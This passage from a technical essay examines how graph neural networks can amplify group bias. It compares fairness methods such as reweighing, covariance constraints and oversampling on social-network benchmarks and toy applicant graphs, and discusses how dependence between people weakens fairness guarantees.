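where $l$ counts the layers. If everyone has 18 neighbours, each round cuts the squared distance to one eighteenth, exactly as averaging cuts the variance in the simple case above.

The proof assumes that the network is a linear GCN that takes plain averages, that the split into a fair part and a residual is possible, and that every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link. The last assumption undermines the conclusion. If links don't depend on group membership, everyone's neighbours are on average the same mix of people, so the two centroids move closer together. With groups of equal size this is the case $h=0.5$, in which averaging over neighbours removes the difference. Lin and colleagues say that each group's centroid stays where it is, but their proof covers only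 the average over the whole population. The theorem is right about the noise, but amplification also requires homophily, which the assumed graph lacks. This agrees with another of their results, that the centroids coincide when every neighbourhood has the same mix of groups, which they later use to design a fairer way of sampling neighbours.

Their experiment is more persuasive, since it uses a strongly homophilous network. On data from the Slovak social network Pokec, they trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN to predict users' labels, without giving either model the sensitive attribute. They then froze the first layer of each and trained a logistic regression (a probe) to predict the attribute from that layer's output. With the MLP's output, the probe classified everyone as belonging to the majority group, so the output contained almost no information it could use. With the GCN's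 output, the probe was much more accurate for people whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority.

The probe worked best for people who belonged to the same group as most of their neighbours. The GCN had encoded something closer to the make-up of a person's neighbourhood than to the person's own group, so the probe could misclassify someone from the minority whose neighbours are mostly from the majority. A successful probe also proves only that the information is present. The parity gaps are needed to judge whether the GCN's predictions depend on it.

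### The benchmark datasets

Most of those gaps come from a few datasets. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) built three of them from real links between people. Researchers built three others by linking people with similar records in an ordinary table.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Sensitive attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | friendships | region | field of work |
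| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | friendships | region | field of work |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | connections on Twitter | US or overseas | salary above the median |
| German | 1,000 bank clients | similar features | gender | good or bad credit |
| Bail (also called Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants | similar features | race | bail or no bail |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card users | similar features | age | payment default |

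The two Pokec datasets come from different provinces, and each contains the users of two major regions. Jiang and colleagues found that about 95% of the links in both datasets join people from the same region. For NBA, the same-group share is 72%. When one group is larger than the other, many links fall within a group by chance. Given the group sizes that Dai and Wang report, if links formed regardless of group, about 54% would fall within a group in Pokec-z and 61% in NBA. The NBA network is therefore only modestly homophilous. Pokec-z, with about 18 links per user, is close to the first row of the table of factors.

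Datasets with the same name can differ in content from paper to paper. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists about 1.42 million links for the Credit dataset, while *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists about 137,000. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) complain that the standard Pokec graphs keep only 1% of the labels and sensitive attributes and provide no information for recovering the rest. They also complain that papers disagree on how many features the users have.

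### Models with and without the graph

Dai and Wang trained four models on each of their datasets, five times each, with no correction for bias. One was an ordinary MLP. A second MLP also received a numerical summary of each user's position in the network, computed in advance with DeepWalk. The other two were a GCN and a graph attention network, a GNN that learns to give some neighbours more weight than others.

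On Pokec-z, the statistical parity gap was 3.8 percentage points for the MLP, 9.9 for the GCN and 9.1 for the attention network. The equal opportunity gap was also larger for the GCN than for the MLP, at 9.1 points compared with 2.2. But the GCN was more accurate, at 70.2% compared with 65.3%, so a developer would have had a good reason to use the graph. The MLP with network positions had a parity gap of 6.9 points, which shows that information from the graph can widen the gap even in a model that does no message passing of its own.

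Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison three years later, with a finer search for good training settings. The parity gaps in percentage points were:

| Dataset | MLP, 2021 | GCN, 2021 | MLP, 2024 | GCN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| NBA | 6.0 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The GCN still did worse on both Pokec datasets, but by 2.0 points instead of 6.1 on Pokec-z and by 1.3 on Pokec-n. On NBA it had the smaller parity gap but the larger equal opportunity gap (3.3 against 0.8). The NBA figures deserve little weight in either direction because Dai and Wang's test set contained about 200 players, with about 50 in the smaller group. Changing one prediction in that group moves the gap by about 2 points.

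Part of the change since 2021 may come from how Qian and colleagues chose which version of each model to report, since a network changes with every pass through the training data. They considered the passes after which the model scored within 5% to 10% of its best on a validation set, and chose the one with the smallest sum of the two fairness gaps. They applied this rule to both the MLP and the GCN, so the comparison is even-handed, but a developer who chose a GCN on accuracy alone might have ended up with a wider fairness gap.

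They adopted a common selection rule because the choice of rule matters so much. To test its effect, they trained one model, a GCN with a fairness method called NIFTY, on the German data and applied three selection rules from earlier work. Picking the fairest version above a minimum accuracy gave a parity gap of 2.6. Picking the version with the lowest validation loss gave a gap of 8.2 at the same accuracy, 69.2%. Picking the version based on how well it ranked people in the validation set gave a gap of 5.6. The paper that introduced NIFTY had used one rule for its own method and another for a competitor.

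On the datasets with artificial links, the graph did far more harm:

| Dataset | MLP gap | GCN gap | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.3 | 36.7 | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Bail | 0.8 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| Credit | 2.3 | 11.5 | 76.9% | 73.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that these graphs add no useful information. Because the links were computed from features the MLP already has, a GCN can gain little from them and may pick up extra noise. The largest differences between an MLP and a GCN in the re-run occur on these graphs, but those differences are weak evidence about social networks. A lender with only a table could avoid the problem by not building a graph. On the three datasets with real links, the GCN gained about 3 to 5 points of accuracy, so the developer does face a trade-off there.

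Even the gap of an uncorrected GCN varies widely between papers. On NBA, it is 2.0 in Qian et al., 4.0 in Lin et al., 7.9 in Dai and Wang, and 9.5 in Lu et al. On Credit, it ranges from 3.5 to 17.9. Differences in links, labels, training sets and stopping rules can all contribute, so a figure from one paper is a poor baseline for a method tested in another.

### Which graphs amplify bias, and for whom

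Network averages can hide differences between people. Loveland and Koutra studied homophily by label, the share of a person's neighbours who have the same label. They asked what happens to people for whom this share is unusual. In their mathematical model, group and label go together in the training data, and the test compares two people who have the same label but belong to different groups. If the typical share is $h$ and both people's share is $h+\alpha$, the gap between their expected scores is the usual gap multiplied by

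$$\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}.$$

With 10 neighbours and a typical share of 0.6, the gap triples for people with a share of 0.9. At 0.3 it is the same size but favours the other group, and at 0.45 it disappears. Loveland and Koutra say the gap grows with distance from the typical share, but their formula only partly supports this. In their experiments on real networks, unfairness rose by up to 24%. The increase appeared when the test population differed strongly from the training population and consisted of people whose neighbours mostly had different labels from their own, in a network where neighbours usually had the same label.

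The design of the GNN also affects how much bias is amplified. *FMP* and *BeMap* both analyse models that blend a person's own features with those of their neighbours, which works best when neighbours are alike. Other designs combine the two more flexibly to handle networks where neighbours differ. In tests on artificial graphs, *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) found that blending models amplified bias in the features at a greater rate than the more flexible designs.

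In the simple case above, each round of message passing multiplies the difference between the group averages by $2h-1$, where $h$ is the own-group share. After five rounds, 59% of the difference remains if $h$ is 0.95, but only 1% if $h$ is 0.7. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, treat message passing as heat spreading through the network. Differences between closely connected people even out quickly, while differences between communities with few links to each other last much longer. If those communities coincide with the sensitive groups, the group difference is among the last to disappear, and it may never disappear if no links cross between them. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues propose changing the diffusion so that the group difference fades faster. They call it an open problem to reconcile why some network structures amplify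 bias and others reduce it.

Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, connect the representations to the predictions. Let $\bar p_k$ be the average predicted probability of a positive label in group $k$, and $\delta$ the largest distance between the groups' average representations. For a model with two possible labels and a final layer with weights $W$, they prove that

$$|\bar p_1-\bar p_0|\;\le\;\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\Big(\|W\|\,\delta+2\max_k\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(WC_kW^{\top})}\Big).$$

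Here $L$ is a constant that limits how steeply the probabilities change with the scores, and $C_k$ describes how much the representations vary within group $k$. As in the simple case, the bound depends on a difference between averages and the spread within groups. However, more spread loosens this bound, whereas Lin and colleagues count less spread as more bias.

The two results concern different problems. If the groups' averages differ, less spread makes the groups easier to tell apart. Even if the averages are equal, predictions can still be unequal, as with the covariance constraint. This applies to average probabilities as well as approval rates, because probability is not a linear function of the score. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 2, while half of the other group have 0 and half have 4. Under the usual logistic formula, the average predicted probability is 88% in the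 first group and 74% in the second. The bound is only an upper limit, and it contains the weights $W$. If averaging shrinks the difference between the groups, training can restore it by enlarging the weights.

Removing links offers a more direct test of whether homophily causes the gap. Lu and colleagues weakened or dropped links between members of the same group, choosing those that involved a well-connected person or formed part of a triangle of friends. They compared the result with the same model on the full graph and with a version that filtered an equal number of links at random. All three versions also penalised unequal predictions during training. The parity gaps were:

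| Dataset | Full graph | Selected same-group links filtered | Random links filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 9.20 | 2.29 | 7.43 |
| German | 1.74 | 3.12 | 2.12 |
| Pokec-n | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

Targeting same-group links clearly helped only on NBA, the smallest dataset. On German, it widened the gap. On Pokec-n, about 95% of links stay within a region, and the simple formula predicts strong amplification. But the gap there was small to begin with, and filtering links at random worked as well as targeting same-group links.

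## Applying the two methods to a model that reads neighbours

Unlike link filtering, reweighing and the covariance constraint change the training rather than the graph, so a developer can apply both to a GNN without changing their formulas. But their effects change, and the simplest kind of GNN is enough to show how.

### Whose features a weight amplifies

Suppose a model averages the features of each person's contacts once and then applies logistic regression to the averages. Write $a_{vu}$ for the share of person $u$ in the average for person $v$. This share is zero if the two have no link. The share $a_{uu}$ is above zero only if the model includes people's own features. The score of person $v$ is then

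$$z_v=\theta^{\top}\sum_u a_{vu}\,x_u .$$

Let $T$ be the set of people with known labels, $w_v$ their weights, and $p_v$ the probability of a positive label that the model computes from $z_v$. Training minimises the weighted sum of the losses over $T$. For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score is the error $e_v=p_v-y_v$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{v\in T}w_v e_v\sum_u a_{vu}\,x_u=\sum_u x_u\Big(\sum_{v\in T}a_{vu}\,w_v e_v\Big).$$

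The last expression regroups the terms of the one before it by the person whose features they contain. In a table, where each "average" is the person's own record, the bracket reduces to $w_u e_u$, the person's own weight times their own error. On a graph, the bracket combines the weights and errors of the labelled people who have $u$ as a contact. Person $u$'s own weight appears only if the model includes people's own features, and then it is multiplied by $a_{uu}$.

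The ten job applicants from the account of reweighing can serve as an example. Call the hired men M1 to M4, the rejected man M5, the hired women F1 and F2, and the rejected women F3 to F5. Now suppose that they know each other as follows:

| Applicant | Company's decision | Weight | Contacts | Men among the contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | hired | 0.75 | M2, M4, F1 | 2 of 3 |
| M2 | hired | 0.75 | M1, M3 | 2 of 2 |
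| M3 | hired | 0.75 | M2, M4 | 2 of 2 |
| M4 | hired | 0.75 | M1, M3 | 2 of 2 |
| M5 | rejected | 2 | F2 | 0 of 1 |
| F1 | hired | 1.5 | M1 | 1 of 1 |
| F2 | hired | 1.5 | M5, F3, F4 | 1 of 3 |
| F3 | rejected | 0.67 | F2, F4, F5 | 0 of 3 |
| F4 | rejected | 0.67 | F2, F3, F5 | 0 of 3 |
| F5 | rejected | 0.67 | F3, F4 | 0 of 2 |

At the start of training, the model gives everyone a 50% chance of being hired, so the error is −0.5 for each person the company hired and +0.5 for each person it rejected. The next table gives the bracketed term for four applicants. If the term is negative, the next training step raises the scores of people whose inputs resemble that applicant's features, and if it is positive, the step lowers them.

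| Applicant | No links | Average of contacts | Average of self and contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (hired) | −0.38 | −1.13 | −0.72 |
| M5 (rejected) | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| F1 (hired) | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| F2 (hired) | −0.75 | 1.22 | 0.48 |

Reweighing gives F1 a weight of 1.5 because the company hired too few women. In the model that averages only contacts, this weight amplifies the features of her one contact, who is a man. M5's weight of 2 amplifies F2's features, which then count against applicants even though the company hired her. Including people's own features weakens both effects, but the sign of F2's number is still the opposite of its sign in the table without links.

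If nobody knew the company's decision on F2, she would have no label and therefore no weight. With the other weights unchanged, her number in the contacts-only column would still be 1.22, because it comes entirely from M5, F3 and F4. Missing labels are common in real graphs. In the version of Pokec-z that Dai and Wang used, 500 of the 67,797 users have training labels, so reweighing assigns no weight to more than 99% of the people whose features the model can use.

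The same structure appears in deeper networks. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *RawlsGCN* that the gradient in any layer of a GCN is a sum over linked pairs of nodes. Each term multiplies one node's features by the error signal at the other. When the terms are grouped by node, each node's part grows with its number of links (weighted by the GCN's normalisation). They regard this as the root cause of GCNs' lower accuracy for people with few contacts.

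A gradient describes only one step of training, but *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) estimates how the finished parameters of a linear GNN would change if a node were removed. One part of the estimate comes from the node's own loss and exists only if the node has a label. The other comes from the change in its neighbours' averages and does not require a label. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025) compares an estimate of this kind with the actual effect of removing single nodes from a GCN's training data. The estimated and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.70 to 0.86, so the analysis describes real networks reasonably well.

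Weights based only on the number of people in each category also ignore where those people are in the graph. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) show in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification* that the decision boundary can shift even when every class has the same number of labelled nodes, because some of those nodes are close to the border with another class. Giving such nodes less weight, and nodes near the centre of their class more, raised a GCN's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 79.1 to 79.8 on one network of scientific papers and from 74.6 to 76.1 on another. These gains are small, and the study concerns classes of papers, not groups of people.

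The errors in the formula matter as much as the weights. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a GCN on seven artificial graphs with increasing bias and compared the two groups' average gradients among misclassified nodes. The difference between these averages correlated with the statistical parity gap at 0.93. On Pokec-z, however, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely.

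The weighted loss is still correct. If we treat the averages as the records, reweighing works as it does for the rows of a table, and the label is still independent of the sensitive attribute among the labelled people. The weights control how much each person's label counts, but on a graph, unlike in a table, they do not also control how much that person's features count.

### A classifier that sees only contacts

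Suppose the company trains a classifier on the ten applicants, and the classifier's only input is whether more than half of a person's contacts are men. This is true of M1 to M4 and F1, all of whom the company hired. It is false of M5 and F2 to F5, of whom the company hired only F2. The classifier therefore accepts four of the five men and one of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the company's own decisions.

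Reweighing changes none of the decisions. The five people with mostly male contacts all have the same label, so the weights can't change their estimated chance of being hired. Among the other five, the weights raise that chance from 20% to 27%, which is still too low for acceptance. F2 would need a weight above 4 to outweigh the other four, and the classifier would then accept all ten applicants.

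The covariance constraint does affect this classifier. Let the score be $\alpha+\beta q$, where $q$ is 1 for people with mostly male contacts and 0 for everyone else. The average of $q$ is 0.8 among men and 0.2 among women, so the covariance is

$$0.5\times0.5\times(0.8-0.2)\,\beta=0.15\,\beta .$$

A limit of $c$ therefore keeps $\beta$ at or below $c/0.15$. For unweighted logistic regression, the decisions stay the same until $c$ falls to about 0.127. Below that value, the classifier accepts everyone, so the gap drops from 60 points to zero. At $c=0$, $\beta$ must also be zero, so every applicant gets the same estimated chance of 60%.

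The constraint thus removes all the predictive power along with the bias. Correct decisions fall from nine to six, the same number the company would get by accepting everyone. The loss is this large because the classifier has only one input. A model with other useful features could rely more on them and lose less accuracy.

Suppose that, after training, M5 gets to know M1 and M2. Two of his three contacts are then men, and the classifier accepts him, although no one's record has changed. The acceptance rate for men rises to 100%, so the gap widens to 80 points. The covariance rises to $0.20\,\beta$, so a model that was exactly at the limit before the new links now exceeds it by a third.

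### Is this just the proxy problem again?

A sceptic could reply that none of this requires a graph. The company could add a column for whether most of an applicant's contacts are men and train an ordinary classifier on it. That column would be a proxy for sex, like job type in the original example, where reweighing also left a gap of 60 points. Zafar and colleagues warn that a model can discriminate through features correlated with the sensitive attribute even when it never uses the attribute itself.

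The objection correctly explains why both methods behave as they do here. Reweighing fails in both cases because everyone in one category has the same label, and the constraint reduces the model's use of any input whose average differs between the groups. This kind of example therefore can't show that the methods are worse suited to graphs than to tables with strong proxies.

The graph does make the proxy harder to find. A developer who checks a table for columns that correlate with sex will notice job type and can decide what to do about it. But no column in the applicants' data records the share of male contacts. A GNN computes that share, or something close to it, during training. *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a diagram of the causes of a prediction, in which the sensitive attribute acts both through a person's features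 and through the pattern of links. Cleaning the columns blocks only the route through features.

A proxy of this kind also depends on what other people do. If F3 and F4 ended their friendships with F2, M5 would be her only contact and the classifier would accept her. In a GCN, a person's input can change even if their own links stay the same. A GCN divides each neighbour's contribution by a number that grows with both people's link counts, so if M1 gains a friend, M1 contributes less to F1's input.

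Job type has neither property. The difference depends on whether a person's current input includes data about others, and not strictly on whether the model uses a table or a GNN. A table column of contact data would change in the same way if the company recalculated it every month, but M5's new contacts would make no difference if the company stored the column once and never updated it.

Such inputs can also make a common test for discrimination give a misleading result. The test changes one applicant's sex and checks whether the decision on that applicant changes. In this example the decision never changes, because the classifier ignores the applicant's own sex. But if M1 were a woman, only half the contacts of M2 and M4 would be men, and F1 would have no male contact. The classifier would then reject M2, M4 and F1, and still accept M1.

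Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, therefore define the effect of a sensitive attribute by changing it simultaneously for a person and everyone within a certain number of steps of them. They criticise most earlier work on counterfactual fairness in graphs for ignoring bias from neighbours' sensitive attributes. By their definition, the effect in this example is 100 points, the largest possible, because the classifier would accept all ten applicants if they were all men and none if they were all women. The same classifier shows an effect of zero in the test on single applicants and a gap of 60 points between the actual groups.

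### Convexity depends on the network, not on the graph

The covariance constraint keeps the training of linear GNNs convex, just as it does for linear classifiers on a table.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions between the layers of a GCN. Without them, $K$ rounds of message passing amount to multiplying the feature table $X$ by a fixed averaging matrix $A$ a total of $K$ times. The developer can compute $\tilde X=A^K X$ once, before training, and then fit an ordinary logistic regression to its rows $\tilde x_i$. With these rows in place of the original ones, the covariance is

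$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(s_i-\bar s)\,\theta^{\top}\tilde x_i=\theta^{\top}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(s_i-\bar s)\,\tilde x_i\Big).$$

For a given graph, the bracket is a fixed list of numbers however many rounds of averaging there are, so the covariance is linear in $\theta$ and the permitted weights form a convex set. Wu and colleagues found that a model of this kind was about as accurate as a GCN on many tasks and trained much faster.

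Although the constraint is still convex, the same limit can have a different effect on a graph. In a simple case, everyone has 18 contacts, 95% of them from their own group. If $\theta$ stays the same, averaging over contacts reduces both the difference between the groups' average scores and the covariance by a tenth. But it also reduces the spread within each group by about three quarters, so the gap in approval rates rises from 20 points to 66. A developer who keeps the value of $c$ that worked on the table could therefore accept a much larger gap on the graph. This problem disappears at $c=0$ in the simple case, because the constraint makes the groups' average scores equal and their spreads are already equal.

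Deep networks lose convexity whether or not the data has links. Suppose a two-layer network multiplies its single input by a weight $a$ and the result by a weight $b$. If the input's covariance with the sensitive attribute is 1 and the limit is 1, the constraint requires $ab$ to be between −1 and 1. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both satisfy it, since each product is 1. The pair halfway between them, (2.125, 2.125), violates it because its product is about 4.5. The permitted set is therefore not convex, even though the example has no graph or nonlinear function. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the product of all the layers' weights with a single matrix.

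Dai and Wang's method, FairGNN, contains a version of the covariance constraint, although they hold that fairness methods for i.i.d. data "cannot be directly applied" to graphs. FairGNN penalises the covariance between the predicted probability and an estimate of the sensitive attribute, which most users in their setting have not disclosed. They write that they use the probability because a GNN's decision boundary is hard to obtain. The distance to that boundary is hard to compute in terms of the original features. But the last layer of their classifier is linear, so it computes a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other. A developer could put that score into the formula by Zafar and colleagues.

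Using probabilities still prevents a single extreme score from offsetting many others, because a probability never exceeds 1. In the earlier example with five women at −1 and one at 5, the women's average score is zero, but their average probability is only 39%. If half the men are at −1 and half at 1, their average score is also zero, but their average probability is 50%, so the penalty captures a difference that the original constraint does not. However, a probability is not linear in the weights, so the constraint would no longer be convex, even for logistic regression.

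Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also measure bias with probabilities rather than decisions, because the jump at the cut-off makes results about decisions hard or impossible to derive. Dai and Wang prove that parity implies zero covariance but do not prove the reverse. They combine the penalty with a second network trained to recover the sensitive attribute from the representations. In their tests on Pokec-z, each part reduced the parity gap on its own, and the two together reduced it further.

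### Copying people who have contacts

For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders redraw the training set. For the ten applicants, the new set would have three hired men, two rejected men, three hired women and two rejected women. The company would have to copy M5 and one hired woman, and remove one hired man and one rejected woman. In a table, this leaves the other rows unchanged.

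On the graph, the company must also decide which contacts to give the copies. Suppose it removes M3 and F4, and gives the copies of M5 and F1 the same contacts as the originals. M1 now has two male and two female contacts, so most of his contacts are no longer men. F2's contacts are now M5, his copy and F3, so most of her contacts are men. The classifier's input has changed for both M1 and F2, although the company neither copied nor removed them. If the copies had no contacts, M1 would keep his original input, but a model that averages contacts would have nothing to average for the copies.

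Research on rare classes has dealt with the same difficulty. SMOTE, a popular method for tables, creates artificial examples partway between two real ones from the same class. Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2021) argue in *GraphSMOTE* that this does not work for links, which either exist or don't, and that a new node would have no links unless the method added them. They train an additional model to predict an artificial node's links. One of the methods they compare avoids the problem by creating the artificial examples after the last round of message passing, when the model no longer needs links.

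Tests of GraphSMOTE show that simple copying is possible but awkward. The tests used Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers, with some topics made artificially rare. Accuracy was 68.1% without correction, 69.2% after copying papers along with their links, and 73.6% with the best version of GraphSMOTE. Weighting the rare topics more heavily, which requires no new nodes, gave 69.7%. In the same test with a GCN, copying was no better than doing nothing (68.2% compared with 68.5%), and GraphSMOTE's best result was 69.9%.

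Li and colleagues encountered the problem in fairness research, although they also found that simple reweighing and oversampling could match specialised methods. They create each artificial person from two real people who share either the label or the sensitive attribute, but not both. Combining both people's contacts would give the new person unusually many links, so they sample contacts to match the link counts in the original graph.

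Artificial nodes can also influence training more than the real ones do. *GraphIFE* (2025) derives that, in the extreme case where artificial nodes far outnumber the real members of a rare class, the model learns to recognise the class almost entirely from the artificial nodes. Any error in their features or links would then affect what the model learns about real people.

Most GNNs train on a sum of losses, so a developer can usually avoid copying people. Counting M5's loss twice has the same effect as giving him a weight of 2 and leaves F2's contacts unchanged.

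## How dependence weakens the guarantee for unseen people

A lender that trains a model under a fairness constraint wants a small gap among future applicants, not just among the people in its training data. The two gaps differ even when applicants are drawn independently. Dependence between applicants usually makes the difference larger and can also make it hard to estimate.

### When every example is independent

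A model that meets a constraint in training will usually violate it slightly on i.i.d. test data (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*). One reason is overfitting, since training searches through many models and may settle on one that looks fair only on the people in the training data.

Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) show in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that if the constraint actually restricts the model, the probability that the trained model satisfies it in the whole population approaches one half as the sample grows. Training pushes the model up to the limit, where the sample is about as likely to understate the gap as to overstate it. More data makes the violations smaller but no less frequent.

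Cotter and colleagues propose choosing the model on one dataset and enforcing the constraint on a second, independent one. The possible violation then depends on the size of the second dataset rather than the complexity of the model. Xue and colleagues instead tighten the constraint by a safety margin. For a 95% chance of meeting the limit, the margin is about 1.645 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error.

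Both remedies rely on independence. If the second dataset consists of friends of the people in the first, a GNN computes its predictions for them partly from the first group's records. The usual formula for the margin's standard error, which divides by the square root of the number of people, is also wrong when their outcomes are correlated.

### Clusters and the effective sample size

Suppose a lender has 500 labelled people, 250 in each of two groups, and a fixed model approves half of each group. If the 500 are independent, the standard error of the statistical parity gap is

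$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{250}+\frac{0.25}{250}}\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points.

Now suppose that they come from 20 workplaces with 25 people each, and that the predictions for any two colleagues have a correlation of $r=0.2$. Write $m$ for the size of a cluster (here a workplace) and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of one prediction. The variance of the total for a cluster consists of $m$ individual variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each:

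$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Here it is $1+24\times0.2=5.8$. Dividing 500 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 86, meaning that the 500 people give the same precision as about 86 independent people. If each workplace contains members of only one group, the standard error of the gap rises by a factor of $\sqrt{5.8}$, to 10.8 points.

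The error rises less when workplaces contain both groups. Whatever raises the predictions for a whole workplace then raises the approval rates of both groups, and most of it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. If a workplace has $a$ members of one group and $b$ of the other, and the groups are equally large overall, the design effect for the gap is

$$1-r+\frac{r(a-b)^2}{m}.$$

| People from each group in a workplace | Design effect for the gap | Standard error of the gap |
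|---|---|---|
| 25 and 0 | 5.8 | 10.8 points |
| 20 and 5 | 2.6 | 7.2 points |
| 13 and 12 | 0.8 | 4.0 points |

When the split is almost equal, clustering even makes the estimate slightly more precise. But in the Pokec networks about 95% of links stay within a region, so circles of friends probably resemble the first row more than the last. Strong homophily helps a GNN amplify the difference between groups, and it also makes that difference harder to measure.

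A lender that overlooks the clusters will set its safety margin too low. It would add 1.645 × 4.5 = 7.4 points and expect to meet the limit 95% of the time. If the true standard error is 10.8 points, it would meet the limit only about 75% of the time, under the same normal approximation.

Reweighing is subject to the same error because it computes its weights from the sample. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other have positive labels in the population, but the sample has 65% and 35%. The weights equalize the two groups' rates in the sample, but in the population they would give weighted rates of 44.7% and 55.3%, putting the second group ahead. If the 500 people are independent, the difference between the groups' rates in the sample is off from the population difference by 10 points or more about 2% of the time. If they come from single-group workplaces and their labels have a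 correlation of 0.2, this happens about 34% of the time.

### Janson's bound

Friendships rarely divide people into separate clusters. A bound by Svante Janson allows for any pattern of dependence. It starts from a dependency graph, which links examples that may depend on each other. Any two sets of examples with no links between them must be independent. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys the results that build on Janson's bound.

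The next step is to colour the examples so that no two linked ones have the same colour. The smallest number of colours that works is the chromatic number $\chi$, which *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) describes as roughly the "amount of dependence". It is 1 for i.i.d. data. For the average $\bar X$ of $n$ values between 0 and 1, Janson's bound is

$$P\big(\bar X-\mathbb E\bar X\ge t\big)\le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\chi}\Big).$$

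The proof splits the sum into sets of examples with the same colour. The examples within each set are independent, so the standard bound for independent data applies to each set. Combining these bounds gives the standard bound with $n/\chi$ in place of $n$. Zhang and Amini give a slightly sharper version that allows fractional colourings.

In the workplace example, all 25 people in each workplace need different colours, so $\chi=25$ and $n/\chi$ is 20, the number of workplaces. The design effect gave a larger effective sample, 86, because it used the strength of the correlation. Janson's bound uses only the presence or absence of dependence, so it must allow for a correlation of 1, where 25 colleagues provide no more information than one. With 95% confidence, Janson's bound rules out overestimating the overall approval rate by more than 27 points, compared with 5.5 points for 500 independent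 people. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024), which derives related bounds, notes that separate clusters of this kind include hard cases where the dependence on the chromatic number is tight.

On Pokec-z, the bound gives no useful information about a two-layer GCN. Each prediction uses the features of everyone within two steps, so two predictions share an input whenever the people are within four steps of each other. If everyone had 18 contacts and no two people had overlapping circles of friends, the number of people within four steps would be

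$$18+306+5{,}202+88{,}434=93{,}960,$$

more than the 67,797 users in the network. Friends do share friends, which lowers the number, while very popular users raise it. Either way, a large share of all pairs probably need a link in the dependency graph.

If every pair of people is linked, $\chi$ equals $n$ and the bound becomes $\exp(-2t^2)$, however many people the lender has labelled. The upper bound on the probability of an error of 10 points or more is then 98%. Even for an error of 100 points, the largest possible, the bound is 14%. Halving the chromatic number to $n/2$ would lower the bound for a 10-point error only to 96%.

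A weak guarantee from Janson's bound does not make the measured gap wrong, because the bound treats weakly correlated predictions like identical ones. For example, if two people each have 18 contacts, one of them in common, and the contacts' features are independent, the averages over their contacts have a correlation of only 1/18, or about 0.06. Weak correlations can still matter when there are many of them. If any two people in the same group had a correlation of 0.01, and people in different groups had none, the design effect for groups of 250 would be about 3.5. That would raise the standard error of the gap from 4.5 to 8.4 points.

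### Sampling at random from a fixed graph

Dependence between users need not prevent a lender from measuring how its model treats current users. A polling company can survey voters who influence each other's opinions, as long as it chooses at random whom to ask. If the graph and the model are fixed, each user has one prediction and one label, so the gap among all users is a fixed number. A random sample of 500 users estimates it with a standard error of about 4.5 points, even if every user's prediction depends on their friends.

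If the lender knows every user's sensitive attribute, it can calculate the statistical parity gap exactly, without a sample, because it already has a prediction for every user. It does need a sample to estimate the equal opportunity gap, which depends on labels that it lacks for most people.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for GNNs. They divide the nodes at random into a training set, a held-out labelled set and a test set. The GNN can use the features and links of all the nodes, but only the labels of the training nodes. Its predictions therefore don't depend on how the remaining nodes are divided between the held-out and test sets. Given the graph and the training set, the errors on the held-out nodes are a simple random sample of the errors on the held-out and test nodes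 combined, whatever the dependence between people.

They use this for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In tests on 15 datasets, the sets reached the guaranteed rate. The only condition on the model is that its output does not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed, and ordinary GNNs meet this condition.

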